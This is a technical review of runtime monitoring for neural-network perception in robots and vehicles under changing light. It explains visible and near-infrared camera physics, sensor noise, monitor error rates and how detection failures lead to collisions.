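# Runtime verification of learned perception under changing light, with visible and near-infrared cameras

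## Learned perception, changing light and the idea of checking at runtime

Learned perception is the part of a machine in which a trained neural network turns sensor data into estimates of the surroundings, such as where the lane runs, how far away an obstacle is and which ground is free to drive on. Self-driving cars, drones and farm robots rely on it, mostly because no other method can reliably pick out a pedestrian in a camera image. The network learns from example images, and its estimates tend to get worse when new images look different from those examples, which can happen at nightfall or after a change of camera. Runtime verification means checking a running system's observed behaviour against a stated property. Applied to perception, it is an attempt to detect a failing network while the machine can still slow down, stop or hand over control, a response that engineers call a fallback.

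### One frame through the machine

*Enabling 24-hour Agricultural Robotics* (2026) reports a field trial of a robot that drives itself along rows of carrots, a convenient example because the system has few parts. A camera produces an array of pixel values, and a segmentation network sorts each pixel into a category to map the traversable ground. A planner lays a path along the middle of this ground, and a standard controller, known as pure pursuit, steers towards a point on the path a short way ahead. The onboard computer processed 14 frames a second while the robot moved at 0.2 metres a second, or about 1.4 centimetres per frame, so one bad frame hardly mattered. A car travelling at 30 metres a second would cover more than two metres between frames at the same frame rate.

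Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write this kind of machine as four equations, one for each step from time *t* to the next:

- sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- control: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- motion: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here s is the true state, such as the robot's position in the row, and e is everything else in the environment that affects the image, including the light. The camera g produces the image o, the network h produces the estimate ŝ, and the planner and controller, together written as π, produce the command u. The last line feeds into the first, so the system is a closed loop in which the estimate affects how the machine moves, and that motion changes the next image.

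Perception error is the difference between ŝ and s, for instance a missed object or a wrong distance. The control line contains only ŝ, so the planner cannot tell a good estimate from a bad one on its own. The output format doesn't help, because a segmentation network labels every pixel of a nearly black frame just as it labels every pixel of a clear one. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that information about uncertainty can disappear at each boundary between components, and they want the perception stage to pass on an explicit "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold. Few networks do this unaided, and their confidence scores are a poor substitute because a network can be highly confident and wrong.

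### Illumination shift and band shift

An illumination shift is a change in lighting between the training images and the images met in use. In the equations above, the values of e then come from a different distribution, while the camera and the network stay the same. A band shift is a change in the wavelengths that the camera records, which changes g. Usually, a network trained on visible images starts to receive near-infrared (NIR) ones. NIR light lies just beyond red, at about 700 to 1,000 nanometres, and ordinary silicon sensors can also record it. In both kinds of shift, the pixel values change but the positions of the carrots and the correct answer do not.

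Machine-learning researchers class both shifts as covariate shift. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, name weather, lighting and sensor characteristics among its causes. They distinguish it from semantic shift, in which the scene contains something new, such as an unfamiliar class of object. Light changes on its own, sometimes within seconds, as at the mouth of a tunnel, whereas a band shift normally follows from a hardware decision or a switch to a night mode, so engineers can anticipate it.

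A good test score does not guarantee that a network will perform well at runtime. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) explain in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that developers usually split one large dataset into a training part and a test part, so both come from the same distribution. The score therefore estimates average performance on that distribution only. The average can also hide failures within the distribution. For example, if 100 of 10,000 test images show dusk, a network that fails on all 100 can still score 99 per cent.

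*Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) reports a simulation experiment that changed only the lighting for three models that navigate by following verbal instructions. In bright light, in environments new to the models, NaVid reached its goal in 22.4 per cent of attempts, RDP in 22.0 and CMA in 18.8. In dim light NaVid fell to 10.0 per cent, while CMA fell to 17.4 and RDP stayed at about 22. Light from the robot itself, a form of active illumination, raised NaVid only to 11.2 per cent. With success rates this low, little can be concluded about finished products, and NaVid's 0.4-point lead in bright light may well be noise. Its fall from first to last is harder to dismiss, and anyone choosing by the bright-light figures alone would have picked the model that did worst in dim light.

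### The operational design domain

Engineers limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, including lighting, in which a system is designed to operate. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe that many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within such a domain, and they regard this as a legitimate engineering choice. Regulators have also taken up the idea. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle-standards forum approved what UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to describe each system's ODD, including weather and lighting.

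A declared operational design domain (ODD) is of limited help with perception, because it describes conditions in the world, such as "daylight", while the network receives pixels. Low sun on a wet road counts as daylight but may look like nothing in the training set. Dario and colleagues make the general point that boundaries at the level of the whole system do not always match boundaries in the data. An out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, can thus occur well inside the ODD. Some engineers therefore restate the domain in terms of image properties such as brightness and contrast, but this does not solve the problem, since two images of equal brightness can differ enormously in how hard they are to interpret. Developers also cannot check the whole domain in advance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025)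 calls complete validation impossible because images have so many dimensions.

### Testing, proof and checking in use

Testing before release means running the system, or the network alone, on a finite number of cases. It is very good at finding failures but provides only weak evidence that there are none. The carrot robot travelled 96 metres without a collision, in new rows and among plants taller than those in its training data. The trial lasted eight minutes and covered some 6,700 frames. If collisions occur independently and at a steady rate λ per metre, the chance of seeing none is exp(−96λ), which stays above 5 per cent until λ reaches about one collision in 32 metres. The trial is an impressive demonstration, but it cannot rule out a collision rate that no farmer would accept. The calculation also applies only to the light conditions during those eight minutes.

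Formal verification at design time uses proof instead of individual test cases. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a property it should have, and a tool proves that the property holds for every input in a specified set. For a classifier h, the property is typically that small disturbances do not change the label, so h(x′) = h(x) for every image x′ within a distance ε of a given image x. No test campaign could cover so many images. But the proof guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the network mislabels x, it gives every image within ε the same wrong label. The guarantee also rarely extends from noon to dusk, because a dusk image generally lies far more than ε from an image of the same scene at noon.

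Ideally, one would prove that the network marks a pedestrian whenever there is one, but nobody can write that requirement in terms of pixels. Dario and colleagues remark that this is usually why engineers turned to machine learning, because a network can learn from examples when engineers cannot write a full specification. Farrell and colleagues likewise list the correctness of a computer-vision pipeline among the things that still need specification languages.

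Engineers can partly work around this problem by assuming a bound on perception error and proving that the rest of the loop is safe as long as the bound holds. This is called a perception contract. For example, the proof might show that the robot never touches a plant provided the estimated row centre is within five centimetres of the true one. The resulting theorem covers the whole machine, but its safety guarantee depends on the assumed bound. A change of light can push the error past that bound, and the guarantee then no longer applies even though the proof is still valid.

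Peper and colleagues try to measure that risk. From recorded runs in one environment, they build a model that allows a range of probabilities for each transition, and a model checker computes an upper bound β on the probability that a run violates the safety property. They then collect runs in the new environment and calculate a probability of at least 1 − γ that the new environment falls within the range the model allows. They can then state with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. This makes the uncertainty explicit, unlike a flat guarantee, but it requires data from the new environment before anyone relies on the result. The evaluation used a synthetic task and a simulated car on a hill.

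Runtime verification checks what happens in an actual run instead of trying to cover every case. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a lightweight but rigorous formal method. A monitor receives a trace, which is a finite sequence of observations from the running system, and checks it against a property. It can do this online, during the run, or offline, from logs afterwards, but only an online monitor can trigger a fallback. Because the check uses observations of the real machine in the real light, it doesn't need a faithful model of the world. However, a trace that satisfies the property so far does not guarantee that the system will still satisfy it a second later.

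Runtime checking works well when the property concerns something measurable. The cases collected by Farrell and colleagues include a robot arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers formalised 20 requirements. Monitors detected faults that the engineers had injected, and the trials revealed limits of the physical hardware that had not appeared in simulation. In a simpler case, Ferreira and colleagues translate "the platform must not collide with a human" into a comparison between the braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly.

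The same work shows where this approach fails. A car's emergency brake should respond differently to a pedestrian and to another vehicle, but the laser cannot tell them apart, and although the raw pixels contain the distinction, no simple rule can be written over them. The missing specification is therefore a problem at runtime too. As recently as May 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* described writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge. Nobody labels the images as they arrive on the road, so a monitor also has no correct answers to compare against. In practice, it checks a substitute, something observable that tends to go wrong when perception does, and its usefulness depends on how closely the two are correlated.

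None of the three activities replaces the others, as Zheng and colleagues also conclude, and they depend on one another. Proof can establish that a monitor's logic is correct, but its alarm threshold usually has to come from tests, which provide no formal guarantee for that threshold.

### Monitors and their four outcomes

A runtime monitor has an input, a rule and an output. A crude one might take the average brightness of each frame as input, apply the rule that brightness must not stay below a fixed value for five frames in a row, and output an alarm when it does. Researchers disagree on whether "runtime monitoring" and "runtime verification" mean the same thing. The useful distinction is that verification needs a stated property, while a monitor may instead apply a threshold to a score learned by another neural network. The brightness monitor verifies its property almost perfectly, but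 dark frames may not be the ones on which perception fails.

Judging a monitor requires comparing its output with how perception actually performed, which someone has to establish afterwards from labelled data. The comparison has four possible outcomes. The table uses illustrative figures for 10,000 frames. Perception fails in 100 of them, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those failures and raises an alarm on 5 per cent of the good frames.

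| | Perception failed | Perception was adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm: 90 | False alarm: 495 |
| No alarm | Missed failure: 10 | Correct silence: 9,405 |

Fewer than one in six alarms is correct, even though the monitor's two error rates look respectable. This happens because failures are rare, and it affects any monitor of a mostly competent network. Lowering the alarm threshold catches some missed failures, but it usually adds many more false alarms than correct ones.

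*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats false alarms as a loss of availability, since each unnecessary intervention takes a working perception component out of use. False alarms can also be dangerous. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) counts the rejection of a safe landing zone as a false alarm, and notes that a drone creates a further hazard if it takes too long to settle on a zone. Counting frames also ignores how much each one matters, so *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three quantities: the safety gain, which is the hazard the monitor removes; the residual hazard, which remains despite the monitor; and the availability cost. The first two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system.

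The four terms depend on what counts as a failure. Many studies score a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images. Ferreira and colleagues would score it on wrong predictions instead, arguing that unfamiliar images are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. If the network reads an unfamiliar dusk image correctly, for example, an alarm is correct under the first definition and false under the second. The second definition is the relevant one for a machine that has to keep moving safely, so the four terms have that sense here.

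Monitors differ most in what they inspect. Some examine the image and the network's internal state for signs that the input is unfamiliar or the network's uncertainty is high. Others raise an alarm when successive estimates break a rule, for example when a pedestrian disappears from one frame to the next. The rest compare sensors, because a camera and a laser scanner pointed at the same road should show the same areas as clear.

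## How visible and near-infrared cameras record a scene

The sensing equation oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ) treats the camera as a single function g, but a change of light or wavelength affects the camera's lens, filter, silicon chip and processing differently. Visible and NIR cameras often contain the same chip. The main difference is a thin filter and, in many cases, a lamp.

Kim and Baek (2024), in *Pixel-aligned RGB-NIR Stereo Imaging and Dataset for Robot Vision*, built a mobile robot whose cameras record both bands through a shared lens. With the symbols slightly changed to avoid clashes, their model of a pixel value is:

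I = n₁ + k · (n₂ + t · R · (E + L))

E is the ambient light at the surface, L is the light from the robot's lamp, and R is the fraction of this light that the surface reflects. The exposure time is t, and the gain (amplification) is k. n₂ is the random noise added before the amplifier, and n₁ is the random noise added after it. The visible and near-infrared (NIR) images have separate values of E, L, R, t and k, so the same scene can be bright in one band and dark in the other.

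### From the light source to the pixel

Sunlight contains plenty of visible and near-infrared light. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) reports that about 43 per cent of the solar energy at the ground is visible and 52 per cent infrared, although silicon cannot detect much of the infrared. At night, most of the light on a road comes from street lamps and the vehicle's headlamps. Regulations restrict the beam pattern of dipped headlamps, which reach only about 60 metres.

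The light then meets a surface. Rough surfaces such as asphalt and clothing scatter it in many directions, so some reaches the camera from almost any angle. A wet road is more like a mirror and reflects most of the light in one direction, so it looks nearly black or very bright depending on where the camera is.

*Potentials of combined visible light and near infrared imaging for driving automation* (Weikl, Schroeder and Stechele, 2022) lists low visibility among the conditions in which near-infrared imaging could help. This is plausible for fine haze, because particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter longer wavelengths less. But fog droplets are as large as the wavelength or larger, so moving from 600 to 850 nanometres should help little in fog.

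The lens then focuses the light on the chip. Glass bends NIR slightly less than visible light, so a lens focused for one band can blur the other unless its designer has corrected for this.

In the chip, each pixel has a photodiode, where an absorbed photon frees an electron. Engineers call the fraction of arriving photons that do this the quantum efficiency. The European Machine Vision Association, or EMVA (2021), gives a handy formula for the number of photons in its standard for measuring cameras:

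photons = 50.34 · A · t · λ · E

In this formula, A is the pixel area in square micrometres, t is the exposure in milliseconds, λ is the wavelength in micrometres and E is the light arriving at the chip in microwatts per square centimetre. For example, a pixel three micrometres across, exposed for 10 milliseconds to green light of 0.55 micrometres at 6.7 microwatts per square centimetre, receives about 16,700 photons. At a quantum efficiency of 60 per cent, these produce roughly 10,000 electrons. The electronics convert this charge to a voltage, amplify it and digitise it.

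A colour camera has a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over its pixels, so each pixel measures only one colour. A processor fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, balances the colours and usually brightens the dark tones. The values that reach the neural network are therefore generally no longer proportional to the light.

### Noise and exposure

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the actual count varies by about √N from frame to frame, and EMVA notes that this follows from basic physics and is the same for every camera. Reading out the charge adds an error of r electrons, the read noise. The two errors are independent, so their variances N and r² add up, and the signal-to-noise ratio is:

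SNR = N / √(N + r²)

Gnanasambandam and Chan (2021), in *Exposure-Referred Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Digital Image Sensors*, derive the same expression from a simplified model that leaves out both heat-released electrons and differences between pixels. They estimate the read noise of conventional chips at two to some tens of electrons. With a read noise of r = 5 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 for a signal of 10,000 electrons and about 9 for a signal of 100 electrons.

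Suppose a coat reflects 10 per cent less light than the wall behind it. If the wall produces 10,000 electrons in each pixel, the difference is 1,000 electrons and the noise is about 100, so the coat stands out even in a single pixel. If the wall produces only 100 electrons, the difference is 10 and the noise is 11. Averaging over many pixels may preserve the outline, but it loses fine detail.

Amplification can't improve a dim image's signal-to-noise ratio, because gain multiplies signal and noise alike. In EMVA's formula for this ratio, the gain cancels out except for a small rounding error from digitisation. A camera can therefore deliver a night image that is as bright as a daytime one but far noisier. A monitor that checks only average brightness would pass this image, but the frame's exposure time and gain would show how little light there was.

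A longer exposure collects more electrons but blurs anything that moves. In 10 milliseconds the carrot robot moves two millimetres, while a car at 30 metres a second moves 30 centimetres. The frame rate also limits exposure time, since a camera taking 30 frames a second cannot expose a frame for longer than 33 milliseconds. Automatic exposure normally works from earlier frames, so it can take several frames to adjust at a tunnel mouth.

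Kim and Baek recorded the exposure time of every frame in a dataset of 43 real scenes and about 80,000 frames, with the gain fixed and automatic exposure running separately for each band. In daytime, exposures were very short in direct sun and longer in the shade. At night, many frames in both bands needed long exposures, but the average NIR exposure was shorter. Indoors, many NIR exposures were short because the robot's lamp lit nearby objects well enough. Exposure times indicate how much light was available to the cameras, which is only indirect evidence of how well a network would perform.

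### Saturation and glare

Too much light causes a different failure, called saturation. A pixel can hold only a limited charge, typically thousands of electrons in a conventional chip, and once it is full, more light does not change its reading. In some cameras, the digital output reaches its maximum before the pixel is full. *High Flux Passive Imaging with Single-Photon Sensors* (2019) models saturation as a hard limit beyond which the pixel gives no usable estimate of brightness.

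The formula above doesn't cover clipped values. Gnanasambandam and Chan point out that a clipped value stops fluctuating, so a simple ratio of output to noise rises towards infinity just when the measurement becomes worthless. They use a corrected ratio that falls to zero instead. This matters for automatic checks of image quality, because an overexposed patch of road appears free of noise.

Dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest signal a camera can record before saturation and the weakest it can distinguish from noise. EMVA defines the weakest signal as the one with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, which is about 5.5 electrons for a read noise of 5 electrons. If the pixel saturates at 10,000 electrons, the range is about 1,800 to 1, or 65 decibels. Li and colleagues cite leading automotive chips with a range of 120 decibels, or a million to one. Designers usually reach such values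 by combining several exposures or gains, which can create artefacts around moving objects.

Glare often comes with saturation but can spread much further. Strong light from the sun or an oncoming headlamp scatters inside the lens and lands on pixels that should be dark, which lowers contrast across part of the image. Glare also affects NIR cameras, because the sun and halogen lamps emit strongly in the NIR and wet roads reflect NIR light as strongly directed glare, much as they do visible light. An NIR lamp can cause glare too. In *Infra-Swarm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), small robots locate one another by 940-nanometre lamps, and their cameras have to adjust the exposure continually so that a nearby robot's lamp does not saturate the image. Reflective road signs can have a similar effect on a car with NIR headlamps, because they send the light straight back.

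### The infrared-cut filter

Silicon responds to light up to about 1,100 nanometres, well beyond what people can see, and the dyes in the colour mosaic do not block the NIR part. Yokogawa, Oshiyama and colleagues (2017), in *IR sensitivity enhancement of CMOS Image Sensor with diffractive light trapping pixels*, found that the red filter is almost transparent above 700 nanometres, while the green and blue filters become transparent more gradually. Without another filter, all three kinds of pixel would record NIR on top of their own colour, and a green leaf, which reflects a lot of NIR, would look washed out or oddly tinted. Makers of colour cameras therefore add an infrared-cut filter, which blocks NIR before it reaches the chip.

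Removing the infrared-cut filter makes the camera sensitive to NIR, but in daylight the image then mixes visible and NIR light. To record only NIR, an engineer has to replace the filter with one that blocks visible light and lets NIR through. Yokogawa and colleagues used a prototype camera to photograph an indoor scene under a halogen lamp, first with a filter that cut off light above 750 nanometres and then with one that passed only 700 to 1,200 nanometres. They kept the lens, gain and 33-millisecond exposure the same. Many security cameras use a small motor to move the infrared-cut filter out of the way every evening.

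A vehicle can record both bands at once in several ways, each with a drawback. Two separate cameras are simple, but they view the scene from different positions, so their pixels do not line up. Aligning them requires the distance to each object, and Kim and Baek call this a chicken-and-egg problem because distance is often what the system is meant to measure. Another design adds NIR pixels to the colour mosaic of a single chip. Kim and Baek object that one exposure cannot suit both bands when a lamp makes the NIR image much brighter. Newer chips partly address this. The sensor for car interiors that Sony announced in October 2025 uses different shutter methods for the two bands and subtracts stray NIR from the colour pixels. Kim and Baek instead use a prism to send visible light to one chip and NIR to another. The pixels align and each chip has its own exposure, but the camera needs a second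 chip and is more complex.

Three other kinds of camera are easy to confuse with NIR cameras. Short-wave infrared cameras also record reflected light, but at about 1,400 to 3,000 nanometres, which silicon can't detect, so their sensors need costlier materials. Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that people, animals and objects emit, mostly at 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres, and need no light source. Event cameras differ in their output rather than their wavelength. Each pixel signals a change in brightness when it occurs, and the camera doesn't produce complete frames at fixed intervals.

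### Sunlight or a lamp

A passive NIR camera depends on the NIR light already in the scene. Daylight contains plenty, but at night the camera needs lamps that emit NIR, such as halogen lamps. White LED street lights generally emit very little NIR, so a street lit by them can look bright to a driver but almost black in a passive NIR image.

An active NIR camera has its own lamp. In Kim and Baek's equation, L is zero for the red, green and blue channels because the lamp emits only NIR, so it does not alter the visible image. If L is much larger than E, the brightness of the scene depends mainly on a lamp that the engineer controls, so it changes little at nightfall. This is the main attraction of active NIR for learned perception, because it removes much of the illumination shift at its source. In strong sunlight, E can be far larger than L, and the camera then behaves much like a passive one.

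If the lamp sits next to the camera, the signal from its reflected light falls steeply with distance. The light reaching each square metre of a surface decreases with the square of the distance. The light reflected from each square metre spreads out again on the way back, but each pixel covers an area that grows with the square of the distance, so these two effects cancel. For a diffuse surface larger than one pixel, in clear air, the signal therefore falls as 1/d², where d is the distance, and moving from 10 to 40 metres leaves one sixteenth of it. An object smaller than a pixel doesn't fill the growing area, so its signal falls as 1/d⁴ and the same move leaves only 1/256.

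This and the noise formula give a rough idea of range. Suppose light reflected from a wall 10 metres away produces 10,000 electrons and r is 5. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 100. At 40 metres the signal is 625 electrons and the ratio is about 25. At 100 metres the signal is 100 electrons and the ratio is about 9. These figures are illustrative, but the signal falls by the same proportion with distance for any lamp.

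*Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues, 2026) describes NIR as the de facto choice for monitoring drivers and passengers, but says that the need for a lamp and the lack of colour limit its use outside the car. Distance helps explain this difference, because a face one metre from the lamp receives 1,600 times as much of its light per unit area as a pedestrian 40 metres away.

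Engineers have two main ways to increase the lamp's share of the light that a camera records in daylight. One is to flash the lamp in short, intense pulses and open the shutter only during each pulse. If the same lamp energy arrives in 0.1 milliseconds instead of 10, the camera collects a hundredth of the ambient light and loses none of the lamp's. The other is to use a narrow filter matched to the lamp's wavelength. Chen and colleagues used one less than 10 nanometres wide and report that it rejected 99.2 per cent of ambient light. They could detect 0.2-watt lamps up to 10 metres away. However, their robots viewed the lamps directly, which is much easier than detecting lamp light reflected from a surface. The reported lighting range of 300 to 800 lux is also typical of ordinary rooms, so the results give little indication of how well the method would work on a road in full sun.

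### 850 or 940 nanometres

Most NIR lamps use LEDs or small lasers at 850 or 940 nanometres. The first advantage of 850 is that silicon sensors respond to it more strongly. Silicon absorbs NIR poorly, and *Thin-Film Quantum Dot Photodiode for Monolithic Infrared Image Sensors* describes absorption as falling sharply around 900 nanometres at the usual photodiode thickness. Even at 850, Yokogawa and colleagues calculated that a flat silicon layer three micrometres thick, typical of modern colour chips, absorbs only 12.5 per cent of the light. A thicker layer would absorb more but let signals leak between small pixels, so they instead etched tiny pyramids into the surface to send the light sideways and dug trenches between pixels to keep it inside each one. These changes raised their prototype's sensitivity at 850 nanometres by 80 per cent.

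Li and colleagues give the quantum efficiency of one commercial technology designed for NIR as 70 per cent at 850 nanometres and 50 per cent at 940. The signal per watt falls slightly less than the quantum efficiency does, because photons at 940 carry less energy and a watt of light therefore contains more of them. The current per watt is proportional to quantum efficiency times wavelength, so the ratio of the two signals is (0.50 × 940) / (0.70 × 850), or 0.79, which makes the signal at 940 about a fifth weaker.

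The choice of chip can matter more than that. At 940 nanometres, Sony reports at least 35 per cent for its new sensor, while the cameras used by Chen and colleagues reach just over 15 per cent. Chen and colleagues also say that the response of standard silicon sensors peaks at 940 nanometres, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure or with the physics of silicon.

However, 940 nanometres has two advantages over 850. A 940-nanometre lamp is invisible, whereas people in the dark can see a deep red glow from an 850-nanometre lamp, which Li and colleagues consider uncomfortable or confusing. The atmosphere also absorbs so much sunlight around 940 nanometres that the solar background is less than half that at 850.

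Whether 850 or 940 nanometres works better depends on the time of day. The table uses illustrative numbers for lamps of equal power and the chip that Li and colleagues describe. At 850 nanometres, the lamp contributes 1,000 electrons and the sun adds 20,000 in daylight. At 940 nanometres, the lamp contributes 790 and the sun 7,900, assuming that exactly half as much sunlight reaches the chip as at 850. The read noise is 5 electrons. The ratio is the lamp's signal divided by the total noise, assuming that the average sunlight is known and can be subtracted.

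| Signal-to-noise ratio of the lamp's light | 850 nm | 940 nm |
|---|---|---|
| In darkness | 31 | 28 |
| In sunlight | 6.9 | 8.5 |

A warehouse robot that works in the dark gets somewhat more range at 850 nanometres than at 940. A camera that has to recognise a driver's face with the sun shining through the window does better at 940, and Li and colleagues report that 940 is now the preferred choice. A passive camera has no such reason to restrict itself to 940, because doing so would only reduce the daylight it receives.

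### What looks different in a NIR image

The most obvious change is in trees and grass, which look bright in NIR. Chlorophyll absorbs most red light but hardly any NIR, and the structure of a leaf scatters NIR back out. Li and colleagues show a road scene in which the vegetation is much brighter in NIR than in the colour image. A hedge that looks darker than the road beside it in visible light can therefore look lighter than the road in NIR, which reverses the contrast but leaves the shapes unchanged.

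A NIR image normally has a single channel, so it doesn't record colour, and surfaces that differ only in colour may look the same. White letters on a red sign, for example, can become unreadable if the red pigment reflects as much NIR as the white one. Stillger and colleagues note that fine texture also changes, while edges and large structures mostly remain. Some materials that are transparent in visible light are opaque in NIR. Ordinary spectacle lenses let NIR through, but lenses with a NIR-blocking coating can hide the eyes from a driver-monitoring camera, and Stillger and colleagues warn that software relying on the pupils can then fail silently.

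On a clear day, shadows should be deeper in a passive NIR image than in a visible one, because blue skylight brightens shadows in visible light and the sky contributes much less NIR. Air molecules scatter light in proportion to 1/λ⁴, so they scatter about 13 times less at 850 nanometres than at 450. The difference in shadow depth shrinks under cloud. At night, an active camera records few shadows because its lamp shines from nearly the same direction as the camera looks, so most shadows are hidden behind the objects that cast them.

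LED signals may be the most serious loss for a road vehicle when a camera's filter blocks visible light. A filament lamp emits much of its energy as infrared, but a red LED emits a narrow band around 630 nanometres and very little above 700. A lit LED traffic light or brake lamp could therefore look switched off, while an older filament lamp next to it looks bright. The effect depends on the exact filter and LED, so a developer would have to test it on the signals the vehicle will encounter. Even if a traffic light is visible to the camera, its colour is lost, and software would have to tell red from green by the position of the lamp.

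## How a change in lighting raises perception error and reaches the vehicle's motion

A change in lighting affects the vehicle's motion only if it alters the network's estimate and the altered estimate then produces a harmful command. Either step may not happen. A detector may still work on an image half as bright as usual, and a car may stay in its lane after one wrong steering command if the next one is right. Researchers have measured the two steps separately more often than together, and a large effect in one does not always mean a large effect in the other.

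### From pixels to errors

Most networks for camera images begin by comparing neighbouring pixels. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch, adds a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Training sets the weights and the constant, which don't change with the light. For example, a unit might find vertical edges by subtracting the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right, and then subtracting 10. A coat with a pixel value of 60, to the left of a wall at 100, gives an output of 30. In a quarter of the light, the values are 15 and 25, and the output is zero. Later layers combine such edges into legs, wheels and whole objects, but in the dimmer light they receive no edge from this unit.

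Real networks are less brittle than this one unit because many rescale their internal values and the camera usually brightens a dark image first. But brightening also amplifies the noise, and a noisy patch contains small edges everywhere. Darkness therefore mostly causes misses, starting with objects that differ little from their background, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat. Headlamps and reflective signs remain visible much longer.

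Glare removes contrast from one part of the image and leaves the rest almost unchanged, so a network can miss the car directly below the sun while finding every other car in view. It also causes reflections inside the lens, which produce bright discs and streaks that resemble lamps and may lead the network to report a false object. Hard shadows create strong edges where no object begins or ends, so the edge of a bridge's shadow can look like a kerb or a lane marking. A sudden change of exposure, as at a tunnel mouth, alters every pixel for several frames. The network may lose objects and then find them again, and tracking software that has dropped an object has to estimate its speed from scratch. None of the experiments described below varied shadows or exposure jumps on their own, so the expected errors for these two are inferred from how cameras and networks work, not from measured error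 rates.

Light can also shift the estimated position of an object that the network detects. On a flat road, a single camera can estimate distance from the point where an object touches the ground. If the camera is H metres above the road, its focal length is F pixels and the contact point appears y pixels below the horizon, the distance is FH/y. With F = 1,000, H = 1.5 and y = 30, a pedestrian is 50 metres away. If dark shoes blend into the road at night and the network places the contact point five pixels too high, the estimate becomes 60 metres, and the planner receives a distance that is 10 metres too long. A shadow at the pedestrian's feet could instead lead the network to place the point five pixels too low, which would give 43 metres. Networks that learn to estimate distance directly probably use similar cues and may well have similar biases.

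Confidence scores help little with these problems. At best, training makes a score match how often the network is right on images like those it was trained on, but that match isn't guaranteed in other light. A planner can discard detections with low scores, but it gets no score for an object the network missed.

### From a wrong estimate to a collision

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) isolated the step from estimate to motion by inserting errors between perception and control in a traffic simulator. A simulated car crossed an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path, in 8,695 runs without inserted errors and 9,661 with them. Five kinds of error each significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed vehicles, a blind region, phantom vehicles, delayed information and an angular drift in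 what the car perceived. A linear drift reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision.

Most errors that light causes have a counterpart in this list. For example, the blind region resembles a patch of glare, and a reflection could produce a phantom vehicle. The controller also treated every inserted error as real, which amounts to misplaced confidence throughout. The experiment measures how much harm an error does once it is present, but not how often dusk or glare produces one. Different errors might be the most harmful at another type of junction.

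For a stationary obstacle, simple mechanics gives the cost of detecting it late. A vehicle travelling at speed v, with a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, stops after a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

A car travelling at 20 metres a second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds before it brakes at 6 m/s², covers 10 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking, or 43.3 metres in all. If the network detects an obstacle from 80 metres away, the car stops with a margin of 36.7 metres. If darkness reduces the detection range to 40 metres, the car is 3.3 metres short of the distance it needs. It has only 30 metres left to brake after the delay, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 · 6 · 30), or about 6.3 metres a second.

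Slowing to 19.1 metres a second would be just enough to prevent that collision, since braking distance depends on the square of the speed. But poor light often comes with poor grip. At 3 m/s², a plausible value for a slippery road, the stopping distance from 20 metres a second is 76.7 metres, which is nearly all of even the 80-metre range. If an obstacle keeps disappearing from the detections and the software waits half a second longer to confirm it, the car travels another 10 metres before it brakes.

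### A stop sign in fog and low sun

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used a stopping distance as the pass mark for perception. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles an hour and passed the camera images to five widely used object detectors, two from the YOLO family and three from the DETR family. All five were trained on the same public collection of photographs.

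At each distance from the sign, the researchers set any confidence score below 0.20 to zero, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five detectors' scores. The mean had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, and then stay at or above that level. This test is strict, because one detector missing the sign is almost enough to fail it. If four detectors give 0.9 and the fifth gives zero, the mean is 0.72, which fails, and the standard deviation is 0.36. The standard deviation measures disagreement between the detectors rather than error, so it is zero when all five miss the sign.

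The first set of simulations combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). A second set added 1,056, many more extreme. In clear weather, with a high sun and nothing in front of the sign, the mean passed 0.75 well before the limit and the five scores converged as the car approached. Fog density and sun height had the most influence of the weather settings. Scores varied most when the densest fog in the first set was combined with a sun 10 degrees below the horizon. The published chart of this effect covers only YOLOv8, so it presumably shows variation between scenarios, not between detectors. Vassilev and colleagues report similar trends for the other detectors.

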